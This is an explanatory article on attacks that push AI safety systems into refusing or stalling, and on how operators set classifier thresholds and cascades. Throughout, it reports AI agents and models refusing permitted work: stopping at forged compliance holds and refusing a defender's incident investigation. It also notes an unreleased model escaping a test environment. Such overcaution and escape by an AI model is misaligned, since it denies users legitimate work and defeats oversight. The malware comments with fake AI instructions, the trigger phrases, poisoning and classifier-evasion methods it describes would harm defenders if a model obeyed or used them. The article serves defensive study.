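Security teams increasingly use language models to read suspicious files. In 2026, researchers found malware containing text that seemed designed to make such a model refuse.

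In June, the security company Socket reported malicious packages on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers install code. Some were altered versions of real bioinformatics tools, and others had names resembling popular packages. According to Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, the packages stole access keys and other credentials from developers' computers. The file that stole them began with a long comment, text that the computer skips when it runs a program. The comment contained fake instructions to an AI system and material likely to trigger its safety rules. That material was about nuclear and biological weapons, according to Schneier (2026) in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*.

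Another company, StepSecurity, read the comment differently, as an instruction for a model to ignore the code below and report the package as clean (quoted in Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*). Both readings may be right, since one comment can contain both kinds of text. But they describe different attacks, because a refusal leaves the scanner with no verdict rather than a false "clean".

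The security company ESET found a simpler version, which it named GuardBreaker, in an attack on a target in Ukraine. The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had put a request for help with building a nuclear weapon into a comment in one of its scripts, which was meant to install a loader (a program that brings in further malware). In other recent attacks, the group had checked whether well-known analysis tools were running, so it was probably treating AI scanners as one more defence to get past.

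These attackers tripped the safeguard with their own files. The legitimate work they wanted to stop was the defender's analysis.

### Did the scanners stop reading?

None of these reports identifies a scanner that the comment stopped. ESET describes only what the comment "aimed" to do, and Socket expects refusals or confusion "in weak pipelines", meaning systems that feed a file to a language model without marking it as untrusted. Socket's own AI scanner flagged one package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the file with the comment, so the detection doesn't show how the scanner would have handled it.

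Conventional checks still worked, according to Socket. Without using a model that might refuse, a scanner can match the file against patterns from known malware, look for the scrambled data typical of hidden code, unscramble the code, analyse its structure or watch what it does.

Laboratory tests suggest that the trick depends heavily on the model. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tried similar material on Claude Opus 4.6 a few months before the June packages appeared. Inert text such as legal threats and weapons terms had no effect in all seven exploratory tests, and the model labeled it dead code or attempted manipulation. Readable code that worked like malware led to a refusal in all three repeated runs. The study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I won't" or the word "malware", so some counted refusals may have been correct warnings.

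Weaker models are easier to push into refusing. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) added alarming text to harmless programs, and two small open models refused in some runs, though fewer than half.

A large amount of text can also prevent a scanner from reaching a verdict. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports 18,400 calls asking seven models to judge malicious scripts with comments that claimed the code was safe. When a script had 1,000 or more comments, some of the most capable models returned garbled text or refusals instead of a usable answer.

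An attacker can easily add a comment without affecting the malware, but the comment can make the malware easier to detect. In Cloudflare's tests, the models detected 99 percent of the scripts in which comments made up more than a quarter of the file, compared with an average of about 67 percent for the whole set without added comments. Part of that gap probably comes from file size, because comments can more easily fill a quarter of a small file, and the models detected nearly all scripts under 500 kilobytes. A passage about nuclear weapons at the top of a bioinformatics package is also conspicuous, and a simple text search could find it.

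### Blocking another person's requests

Researchers had studied tripping before it appeared in malware. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024, Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who alters the template that a victim's software adds to every request. The service then rejects the victim's ordinary questions as unsafe.

The main targets were versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels conversations safe or unsafe. The researchers used an automated search to find short phrases that didn't seem harmful but triggered the guard, then added them to harmless requests, including general questions, programming tasks and maths problems. With full access to Llama Guard 3, they found phrases averaging 40 characters that, when added to the end of the requests, got 98.8 percent of them blocked. Restricting the search to English words hardly reduced the success rate.

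The newer guard was easier to trip than the older one. With the phrase inserted at a random position, the first Llama Guard blocked 53.5 percent of requests and the third blocked 83.5 percent. A developer who measures only how many harmful requests a guard catches wouldn't notice this change.

Attackers who could only send queries were less successful, especially against stronger models. Putting the phrase at the end of the request caused 85 percent of requests to be blocked on Llama Guard 3, 53 percent on GPT-3.5 and 15.5 percent on GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that models that reason are harder to fool, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't reason at length before it answers.

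The researchers also tried tampering with the models' training. Twenty planted examples taught GPT-3.5 to refuse 78 percent of harmless requests that contained an innocent-looking trigger sentence. With the same method, GPT-4o refused only 12.5 percent of such requests.

To attack the template, an adversary needs access to the victim's computer or a victim who copies a template from a dishonest source. Someone with that much access could simply break the software, but the researchers argue that a run of refusals is harder to recognise as sabotage. That is plausible, but the attack then suits an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed, and a victim can end it by inspecting the template.

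### Warnings that look genuine

Later attacks need neither a foothold nor odd phrases. If an AI system reads outside documents, an attacker can plant a readable warning in one of them. *SafeRAG* (2025), a set of security tests for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, includes fake safety warnings that the evidence is badly distorted, with instructions for the model to refuse.

Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, measured the effect on agents that do office tasks. Each of the 51 tasks had a clean version and a version with a fabricated compliance hold, a notice forbidding any action until a review was complete. The notice was clearly marked as unverified, and the official records were the same in both versions. Xiao counted the pairs in which an agent completed the clean task but failed the one with the notice.

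With the original instructions, this happened in 22 percent of pairs for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 27 percent for GPT-5.4 and 10 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Xiao then added an instruction to put caution first, and the rates rose to 65, 41 and 86 percent. Gemini still completed 96 percent of the clean tasks, so an operator who tested the new instruction only on ordinary work would have seen no problem.

The added instruction told agents to stop and report to the user if they found any sign of a hold or restriction, so the increase is partly due to agents following instructions. It can still be harmful, because operators do write such instructions, and one agent stopped even though it had noticed that the official record showed the document as approved. But stopping to ask delays the task, and an available user can correct the mistake quickly.

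An agent may respond more to alarming wording than to the facts behind it. In seven document tasks, Xiao described the same legal hold either as an emphatic warning or as plain facts about a court case. DeepSeek held back in all seven tasks with the warning and in none with the facts. DeepSeek showed no such difference in a second set of tasks about publishing documents, so this isn't a general rule.

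Outsiders can attack programming agents through the projects they work on. *From Shield to Target* reports that text planted in a project's files caused false medium and high risk ratings for legitimate actions. The same checks had previously given no high ratings. When planted in the worst location, the text also raised the checking time for a typical task from about 138 seconds to over 59 minutes. The file stays in the project, so it can slow the agents of every developer who opens it later.

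### Refusals that nobody provoked

Accidental refusals give some idea of the harm an outsider could do by triggering one on purpose. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, reports that Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open model with fewer restrictions, delayed the company's response.

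Bianco doesn't say how long the delay was. He points out that Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting open models, while most organisations couldn't. Their analysts would have to go back to working by hand during an attack each time a model refused. He advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a substitute ready.

He is arguing for fewer restrictions on defenders, and one incident can't show how often such refusals matter. But it does show that a defender's most important requests can resemble an attacker's. An intruder who knows which model a company relies on might therefore try a subtler version of the malware comments, leaving material in the company's logs or files that makes the model more likely to refuse investigators' requests.

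### Failing open and failing closed

The damage from a trip depends on what the system does when a check produces no verdict. A system that lets the action through fails open, and one that blocks it fails closed. A refusal lets the malware through only if the scanner fails open, whereas a false "clean" verdict lets it through either way. A system that fails closed helps an attacker who wants to deny service.

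*From Shield to Target* measured both outcomes with a shopping agent on a test website. A separate safety model checked each action, and hidden text on the pages made it run for much longer than usual. Without the hidden text, the agent completed five of ten tasks.

| Condition | Tasks completed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text, no time limit | 4 of 10 | The average check took 35 seconds instead of 1.3 |
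| Hidden text, fails open after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | The agent submitted a payment without a safety review |
| Hidden text, fails closed after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | The system blocked 34 of 55 actions |

With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two could easily be chance. The payment and the blocked actions are more informative. Ten checks timed out during the 11-step checkout, so the system that failed open had almost no protection when money was at stake.

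The better choice depends on the costs. Let h be the share of unfinished checks that concern harmful actions, L the loss from letting one of those through, and B the cost of blocking a harmless action. Failing closed is cheaper when

h × L > (1 − h) × B.

If L is 99 times B, failing closed has the lower expected loss whenever h is above 1 percent. Suppose 2 of 100 actions with unfinished checks are harmful. An attacker who adds 200 harmless ones lowers h to about 0.7 percent, and failing open then has the lower expected loss. An operator who updates the policy from recent traffic could therefore let through a harmful action that arrives later. Choosing the policy separately for each kind of action limits this, because a payment can fail closed while a page view fails open.

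As a third response, Zscaler recommends that malware scanners treat a refusal as a missing result and "escalate it and never clear it". ESET also wants missing output to trigger further checks. This defeats the simplest version of the weapons comment, since a refusal now leads to more checks on the file.

The rule works only if the software detects that the result is missing. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies attacks that make a model give an evasive answer, which a search for refusal phrases could miss. It is safer to clear a file only when the model returns a definite verdict in the expected form. This doesn't help against planted text that causes the model to report the file as clean.

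### Flooding the reviewers

Escalated cases often go to a team of people, whose capacity is small and hard to increase quickly. ESET notes that attackers could steer AI agents toward actions that require human review and exploit the delay.

Suppose a team can review 100 cases an hour and normally receives 80. If an attacker causes another 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 40 cases every hour. After eight hours, 320 cases are waiting, and a new one waits 3.2 hours if the team takes them in order.

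The delay continues after the attack stops. Only 20 reviews an hour are left over for the backlog, so clearing it takes another 16 hours. In general, if the team has capacity c, receives g genuine cases an hour and faces a induced cases an hour for T hours, then

time to clear the backlog = T × (g + a − c) / (c − g).

The attacker only has to exceed the spare capacity c − g, which here is 20 cases an hour, and doesn't have to match the genuine traffic. A team that runs at 95 percent of its capacity to save money starts to fall behind at just over five induced cases an hour.

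To clear 140 cases an hour, reviewers would have to spend about 29 percent less time on each, and they would probably make more mistakes. If the system approves cases that wait too long, an attacker can also use the flood to get harmful actions approved. If it rejects them, genuine users lose service.

The closest measurement comes from an automated queue. In one experiment in *From Shield to Target*, four agents shared a single safety check. One agent read a poisoned document, and checking it took more than 12 minutes. The other agents waited 113 to 146 seconds, and the system completed 23 percent less work. A human team differs because a person can recognise a repeated trick and dismiss the rest of the batch. Separate queues for different customers or sources would also stop one of them from delaying the others.

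### Keeping outside text away from the decision

Zscaler and Cloudflare both advise operators to separate the material under inspection from the instructions to the model. Cloudflare suggests doing this by deleting comments before the model reads the code. This takes little effort and would have removed the text in both malware cases, though Cloudflare gives no detection rates for scripts without comments. An attacker could respond by moving the text into variable names or into lines that never run. Cloudflare also suggests replacing variable names with neutral ones.

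Marking the text as untrusted probably helps more against false "clean" verdicts than against refusals. A model may learn not to obey instructions inside a file, but a safety classifier that reacts to the subject of weapons can still flag the file's text.

A rigid format can keep an outsider's text out altogether. In 12 of the 63 pairs of tasks Xiao started with, the agent's tools discarded the free text, so the warning never reached the agent. A rigid format works for order numbers and dates, but not for a task that consists of reading documents.

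An agent that has to read outside text can check its claims. Xiao labelled each record with its source and told the agents to confirm a warning against official records or the document itself before stopping. The table shows how many tasks with a false warning the agents completed under each instruction.

| Type of task | Model | Original instructions | Told to be cautious | Told to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
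| Analysing documents | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Analysing documents | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 33% | 73% |
| Analysing documents | Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Publishing documents | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69% | 19% | 75% |
| Publishing documents | GPT-5.4 | 50% | 31% | 38% |
| Publishing documents | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 38% | 75% |

Verification undid most of the damage from the cautious instruction, except for GPT-5.4 on publishing tasks. Verification wasn't clearly better than the original instructions on those tasks. There were only 15 document-analysis tasks and 16 publishing tasks.

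When Xiao forged the label on the false warning, the document-analysis agents mostly still checked the official record and carried on. When Xiao also changed the official record, they stopped in at least 93 percent of cases, which was correct given the information they had. The method therefore depends on records that an attacker can't alter. Xiao also supplied the source labels by hand, so a real system would still need a way to establish where each text came from.

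An agent that ignores false warnings must still heed real ones. In seven publishing tasks with confidential material, DeepSeek leaked it in three tasks under the original instructions and in two when told to verify. GPT-5.4 went from two leaks to three, and Gemini from four to one. This small test shows no consistent harm from telling agents to verify, but it doesn't show that confidential material is safe.

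### Adding a second model

ESET advises against letting any single model decide that code is safe. A second model helps most if it isn't affected by the text that trips the first. The phrases that Zhang and colleagues made for Llama Guard 3 caused the closely related Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8 percent of requests, but GPT-4o to block only 0.7 percent. Pairing two versions from the same family may therefore add little protection.

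Readable text transfers between models more easily than odd phrases do. Xiao's fake notice affected models from three companies. In *From Shield to Target*, text developed on one open safety model made other models, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, write at least 13 times as much as usual before reaching a verdict.

How the system combines the two answers also matters. Suppose planted text independently makes each model refuse 20 percent of the time. If either refusal blocks the request, the attacker succeeds 36 percent of the time, up from 20 percent with one model. If both must refuse, the attacker succeeds only 4 percent of the time. But if each model independently catches 90 percent of harmful requests, requiring both to refuse lowers detection to 81 percent.

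Replacing the checker with a more capable model isn't a reliable defense. *From Shield to Target* argues that stronger models take longer because they follow the planted text more faithfully, but its results are mixed. On the shopping site, the text made the small GPT-4o-mini write 39 times as much as usual, but made the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 write only 4.5 times as much.

For malware analysis, the second model could be one with fewer restrictions, like the open model that Hugging Face used. It is less likely to refuse to analyze a file because the file mentions weapons. It could still misclassify a malicious file because of a comment that calls the file clean, so the conventional checks remain useful.

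## Where should the thresholds sit when some inputs are adversarial?

For ordinary traffic, the best threshold follows from how much harm each kind of mistake does. That calculation fails for adversarial traffic, because an attacker who can move the score also changes how much risk a given score indicates. Operators can respond with a second classifier, a random threshold or a running total for each account. Each helps against some attackers but gives others something new to exploit.

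### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_f the cost of a false alarm and C_m the cost of a miss. As in the choice between failing open and failing closed, the operator compares the expected costs of the two mistakes. Restricting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m, or equivalently p > C_f/(C_f + C_m).

If a miss again costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 percent.

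The harm from a false alarm depends on what the restrictive mode does. Falling back to a slightly weaker model does an honest user little harm, which justifies a low threshold. Suspending a whole organisation does far more harm and requires stronger evidence, so a system with both responses needs a separate threshold for each.

Operators often work with error rates instead of probabilities. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of a detector for cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models by minimising a weighted sum of two error rates. The false positive rate on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, and the share of attacks missed had a weight of 5. Error rates ignore how common each kind of request is, so the weights alone don't show how bad one miss is compared with one false alarm. If one request in 100,000 is an attack,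 these weights treat a miss as about 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

They had first tried a weight of 1 on misses. Their chosen detector then flagged 0.21 percent of ordinary prompts and missed 16.7 percent of plain attack requests. With a weight of 5, it flagged 0.7 percent and missed 8.6 percent. (They picked the best of 100 training runs under each weighting, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.)

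### Most flags are false when harm is rare

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95 percent of the harmful ones and flags 0.05 percent of the rest. That produces 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.9 percent of the flagged requests are harmful.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, use a form of Bayes' rule that shows why:

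odds of harm after a flag = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate).

Here a flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.0005, or 1,900, which raises them from about 1:100,000 to only about 1:53. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent.

A classifier like this is still worth using to restrict flagged requests if a miss is more than about 53 times as harmful as a false alarm. That is plausible when restricted requests go to a fallback and a miss could help someone build a weapon. The classifier would be a poor basis for closing accounts, since about 98 of every 100 flags would be on harmless requests.

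The figure of 53 is an average over all flagged requests. Requests just above the threshold are less likely to be harmful than those far above it, so an operator deciding whether to move the threshold should look only at the borderline cases.

### When the attacker chooses the score

The break-even rule assumes calibrated scores, meaning that about one in 200 requests scored at 0.5 percent is harmful. An operator can check this only on past traffic. Suppose 10,000 past requests scored about 0.5 percent and 50 of them were harmful. With a threshold of 1 percent, the system was right to let them all through. Attackers then disguise 200 more harmful requests so that they get the same score. Now 250 of 10,200 requests, or about 2.5 percent, are harmful. The system should restrict the whole group, but it lets them through because they still score about 0.5 percent.

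An unfamiliar attack can have the same effect without any disguise. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, tested classifiers that screen web requests and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more thorough check. They left one type of attack at a time out of the data used for training and setting thresholds. One type was path traversal, an attempt to reach files that a website isn't meant to expose.

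They trained ModernBERT, a small language model, ten times on attack types other than path traversal. In every run, it escalated at least 98.4 percent of attacks of the types it had trained on, but it gave between 37 and 60 percent of path traversal attacks a less than 5 percent probability of being attacks, on a scale that assumes half of all requests are attacks. A statistical rule that should have let through at most 5 percent of attacks, provided new attacks resembled old ones, let through 65 percent of the path traversal attacks.

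A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks also overstates how well a system detects attacks from people who adapt. The Gemini detector missed 8.6 percent of plain attack requests but 42.5 percent of requests that a language model had rewritten to disguise them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was used as a classifier, its miss rate rose from 8.6 to 20.7 percent. Each request was rewritten only once, so an attacker who kept trying would probably evade detection more often.

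Kisielewicz and colleagues let an automated search edit attacks while it read the classifier's score. They tested two commercial classifiers, Jev from TypeSafe and Clef from Cloudflare. The table shows the share of originally escalated attacks that got past the classifier after editing. Each row uses a different threshold, set by the share of harmless requests that the system may escalate.

| Harmless requests escalated | Attacks that got past Jev | Attacks that got past Clef |
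|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 26% |
| 1% | 71% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 97% |

At the high threshold in the last row, Jev stopped no attacks that used the search, but without the search it still escalated 82 to 97 percent of each unfamiliar attack type. An operator who looked only at the figures without the search would conclude that a high threshold saves a lot of work for little loss of detection.

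One response is to lower the threshold by as much as an attacker can lower the score. This works only if the attacker can't lower it far. The search brought some attacks' scores down from above 0.96 to about 0.2. The 5 percent threshold was also roughly 0.2, so lowering it by the same amount would have put it below zero.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) looked for mathematical guarantees rather than test results. It defined regions of harmful content for three classifiers and checked whether each region lay entirely above the threshold. In the strictest version, every region contained a point that the classifier scored below the threshold. A looser version certified 90 percent coverage for one classifier, 80 percent for another and 55 percent for the third, which reached 100 percent with a more cautious threshold. Such a point may not correspond to any sentence that a person could type, so the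 check can overstate the danger, but it does show how much the guarantee depends on the threshold.

### Two-stage safety classifiers

In a cascade of safety classifiers, an operator can set a low first threshold without restricting everyone who crosses it. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second classifier, which uses more compute, so C_f in the break-even formula is small, which lowers the first threshold.

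*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a cascade, which Anthropic's researchers built to stop jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the first threshold to catch the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections. They set the second threshold so that the second stage alone would flag 0.1 percent of a public set of conversations. About 10 percent of traffic reached the second stage.

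The first stage cost about a third as much per request as the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the average cost per request is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units.

The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433 of this, or 77 percent, which matches the figure in the paper. An attacker who forced every request to the second stage would raise the average to 1.333 units, about 3.1 times the normal average and a third more than running the second stage alone.

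The later production version replaces the first classifier with a probe, a small calculation on numbers that the protected model already produces while it answers. The probe therefore adds almost no computation. The probe escalates about 5.5 percent of traffic. For those requests, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55 percent) and the second classifier's (45 percent).

The table compares the compute used by the two versions, with Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers set to 100. The figures for forced escalation are calculations that assume the probe uses no compute. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test such an attack.

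| System | Normal cost | Cost if every request is escalated | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | 27.8 | about 86 | × 3.1 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | about 64 | × 18 |

As with routers, an attack can increase resource use by a larger factor in the more efficient system. That system still uses less than the other one under attack, so an operator with enough capacity for the worst case loses nothing by choosing it. An operator who plans for normal use could run out of capacity very quickly.

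An attacker could plausibly force escalation on this scale. When Kisielewicz and colleagues added meaningless padding to harmless web requests, Clef's escalation rate rose from 4 to 97 percent and Jev's rose from 5 to 43 percent.

Anthropic ran the production version on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 percent of requests. Nearly all of those flags were presumably false, so this rate is close to the false positive rate in the example of 10 million requests. The version with two classifiers had flagged 0.036 percent.

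Testers then attacked the production version about 198,000 times over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No attack got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The older version, which used two classifiers, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce one or two, so finding one in the newer version is weak evidence that it is more robust. The counts also depend on who is looking, and experts outside the bounty programme found attacks on the older version that worked across the questions, using substantial effort and automated tools.

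### What a cheap first stage discards

The second stage can't correct a miss by the first, because it never receives the request. The system's detection rate therefore can't exceed that of the first stage, which uses the least compute, and a first stage that catches nearly all known attacks may still miss new ones.

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this by putting a filter that takes less compute in front of Jev. The filter forwarded the 20 percent of traffic it ranked most suspicious. They set Jev's threshold so that the whole cascade escalated about 5 percent of harmless requests. The table shows how many path traversal attacks the cascade escalated when the trained filters' training data included no attacks of that type.

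| First stage | Path traversal attacks escalated |
|---|---|
| None (Jev checks everything) | 99% |
| Hand-written rules | 97% |
| ModernBERT | 79% |
| Statistical model of short character sequences | 19% |

The two trained filters missed attacks that Jev would have escalated. Used alone with the same 5 percent allowance, ModernBERT escalated 99.8 percent of path traversal requests when its training data included that attack type and 55.4 percent when it didn't.

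The hand-written rules did well here, but they missed some kinds of attack. On 423 attacks from 2025 and 2026, the cascade that began with the rules escalated 73 percent, while Jev alone escalated 98 percent. The cascade escalated only 29 percent of the attacks that get around a login. These often look like ordinary use of a website, and the rules gave most of them a score of zero.

Jev's figures may overstate its performance, because its developer hasn't disclosed the training data, which could include these publicly known attacks. Jev also escalated 37 percent of harmless requests that had the same layout as the recent attacks, so part of its success comes from reacting to the form of a request. The comparison still gives operators a practical test, in which they leave one kind of attack out of the first stage's training and count how many examples of it still reach the second stage.

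### When two stages make the same mistakes

Suppose the first stage flags 95 percent of harmful requests and the second, tested separately, flags 90 percent. It is tempting to multiply these and say that a cascade in which both must flag a request detects 85.5 percent. The correct calculation uses the second stage's rate on the requests that the first has already flagged:

detection = D₁ × (share of the harmful requests flagged by stage 1 that stage 2 also flags).

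The cascade's detection rate equals D₁ × D₂ only if the two stages err independently. It is 90 percent if the second stage would also miss every request that the first misses, and 85 percent if the stages never miss the same request.

Whether the two stages make independent errors has little effect on detection but can have a large effect on false positives. Suppose the first stage flags 10 percent of harmless requests and the second flags 0.1 percent. If their errors are independent, the combined false positive rate is 0.01 percent. If the first stage also flags every harmless request that the second flags, the combined rate is 0.1 percent, ten times higher.

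Noumi and colleagues work through an example from testing AI systems for jailbreaks, in which 5 percent of attempts succeed. A crude scorer catches 90 percent of the successes but wrongly counts 30 percent of the failures as successes, so only 14 percent of its positive verdicts are right. Adding a second judge that catches 85 percent of successes and miscounts 10 percent of failures raises that to 57 percent if its errors are independent of the scorer's. If the judge repeats the scorer's mistakes, the figure stays at 14 percent. The rates are assumed, but the calculations explain the advice to use a second stage from a different provider, or one that uses a different kind of evidence.

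Some systems let either layer block a request, so an attack has to get past both. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual arithmetic, in which the miss rates of independent layers multiply. With two layers that each miss 10 percent, the system misses 1 percent. If the misses have a correlation of φ, the share that passes both layers is

0.1² + φ × 0.1 × 0.9.

Real correlations can be substantial. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test of a seven-layer jailbreak defence in which φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 measurable pairs of layers. At those values, the system in the example would miss between 3.7 and 7.8 percent of attacks instead of 1 percent. The paper also found correlated errors between language-model judges from different vendors, so changing vendors doesn't guarantee independence.

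In the seven-layer test, nearly all of the correlation between the layers' failures disappeared once the researchers grouped attacks by difficulty. The layers failed together mainly because some attacks were hard for all of them. This should not reassure an operator much, because an attacker will concentrate on those attacks.

A probe and a separate classifier seem to complement each other better than two classifiers do. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a small classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and used less compute. The probe works from the protected model's internal state and the classifier from the text, which may be why their mistakes differ. The test used existing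 attacks, so it doesn't show whether the advantage would hold against an attacker who targeted both.

### Two thresholds instead of one

A second check is most useful when the first score leaves real doubt. Suppose the check costs c and is always right. It is cheaper than letting the request through when p × C_m > c, and cheaper than restricting it when (1 − p) × C_f > c. The system should therefore run the check when

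c/C_m < p < 1 − c/C_f.

If the loss is 1 unit for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.1 for running the check, the check is worth running when the estimated risk is between about 0.1 and 90 percent. This range replaces the single threshold of 1 percent, and the system decides automatically only outside it. Real checks make mistakes, which narrows the range.

Kramár and colleagues built this arrangement for Gemini. A probe scores the request, and the system compares the score with two thresholds. It treats the request as harmless if the score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. If the score falls between them, a language model classifies the request.

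To find the thresholds, the researchers started by sending every request to the language model, then moved requests to the probe from both ends of the score scale, each time choosing the end where avoiding a call to the language model added the least error. Sometimes the error fell, because the probe was right where the language model was wrong. The best pair of thresholds sent few requests to the language model (the paper gives 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another). The combination made fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

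An attacker can exploit the two thresholds in three ways. A harmful request that scores below the lower threshold avoids the language model's check. A harmless request pushed between the thresholds makes the operator run an extra check. A harmless request pushed above the upper threshold is flagged without that check, which helps an attacker who wants to trigger the restrictive mode. Anthropic's production cascade partly avoids this last problem, because a high probe score leads to a second check whose result counts for nearly half of the final score.

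Some vendors publish recommended thresholds. According to *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026), TypeSafe recommends that customers review a request at a probability of 0.35 and act on it at 0.70. Attackers can read these recommendations too, so an operator who follows them reveals its thresholds.

### Should the threshold be random?

A fixed threshold lets an attacker aim just below it. *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) models this as a game. In its example, an attacker tries to break into a server by guessing passwords, and the defender investigates anyone who guesses too fast. If the speed limit is fixed, the attacker guesses just below it. If the defender sometimes applies a much lower limit, fast guessing becomes risky and the attacker does better to slow down.

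One study calculated the best strategies for 34 sets of error rates from a real network intrusion detection system. When the attacker knew in advance how likely the defender was to choose each threshold, randomizing the threshold lowered the defender's expected cost by 5 to 20 percent compared with the best fixed threshold, and by 15 percent on average. When both sides chose at the same time, the average reduction was 9 percent. In one case, the best strategy still used the usual threshold 54 percent of the time, and used lower ones just often enough to discourage strong attacks.

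This works only if getting caught hurts. Let g be the attacker's gain from a successful attack, w the penalty for a failed one and q the chance of detection. Attacking pays when

(1 − q) × g > q × w.

If the system catches 90 percent of attempts, the penalty for being caught must exceed a ninth of the gain from succeeding to deter anyone. Losing an established company account might be a large enough penalty, but losing a free account that took a minute to open probably isn't.

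When attackers can retry without penalty, randomness helps them. If a random system has a 90 percent chance of catching a particular attack on each attempt, the chance that it catches ten attempts in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so an attacker who sends the same attack ten times has about a 65 percent chance of getting through at least once. A deterministic system gives the same result for the same input every time, so repeating an attack gains nothing.

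Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed this on an image classifier in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They also found that three published defences kept most of their protection when the random numbers were fixed. In the worst case, the share of images classified correctly under attack fell from 88 to 67 percent, but alternating between two fixed patterns raised it to 83 percent.

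Jev's answers vary from one call to the next, which both hinders and helps an attacker. When Kisielewicz and colleagues resubmitted the edited attacks that had got past Jev, it escalated them in 60 percent of its answers, so many of the attacker's successes were luck. But an attacker who can resend a request gets another chance each time. Clef gave identical answers, so every attack that had got past it did so again.

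Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds for Gemini because adversaries can make repeated attempts. They also prove that the policy with the lowest error on their data never needs randomness, but the proof covers a fixed set of requests, not an opponent who reacts. According to *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, published findings on randomization conflict, and a random mixture of classifiers outperforms the individual ones only under certain conditions.

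An operator could draw a random threshold once for each account and keep it. Attackers wouldn't know the exact value in advance, and resending a request wouldn't change it. They could still learn it by trial and error, or open another account to get a new one.

### Scoring an account instead of a request

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a series of near-copies of refused requests as a strong sign that someone is working towards a jailbreak. A system that scores each request separately misses this pattern.

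A threshold applied to each message can also miss harm that someone has divided into parts. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations in which every message stays below the threshold while the conversation as a whole becomes unsafe. Reading the whole conversation helps but doesn't solve the problem. The Gemini detector missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several messages, about three times its miss rate for single requests.

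*Magnet* (2026) deals with attackers who spread their work over separate conversations, such as asking for a login form in one and code for sending email in another. It compares two ways to combine the conversations. One picks the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's conversations and has a language model judge them together. The other keeps a list of the capabilities the user has gained and never removes any.

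The method of combining scores determines who gets flagged. A plain sum penalises heavy use, because a thousand harmless requests that score 0.002 each add up to 2, while twenty suspicious ones that score 0.05 each add up to only 1. An average avoids this, but an attacker can lower it by adding harmless requests. Those requests can't shrink a list of the capabilities a user has collected, or push a highly suspicious message out of the user's top 20. But an honest programmer who builds websites for years will probably collect many of the same capabilities as a fraudster.

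Small error rates also add up over an account's many requests. With a false positive rate of 0.05 percent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag. A rule that restricts an account after a single flag would affect many frequent users. Requiring three flags lowers the chance to about 1.4 percent, if false flags occur independently.

False flags usually aren't spread evenly across users, because the same people keep asking the same kinds of question. The Gemini detector flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary prompts but 6.7 percent of harmless cybersecurity questions. At that rate, a security specialist who sends 1,000 such questions would collect about 67 flags. In the web study, Jev escalated none of the harmless requests to 11 of the 21 websites, but it escalated 88 percent of those to another site, whose software added a stray pair of brackets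 to its requests. An operator who sets an account threshold based on average users will mostly restrict specialists and people with unusual software.

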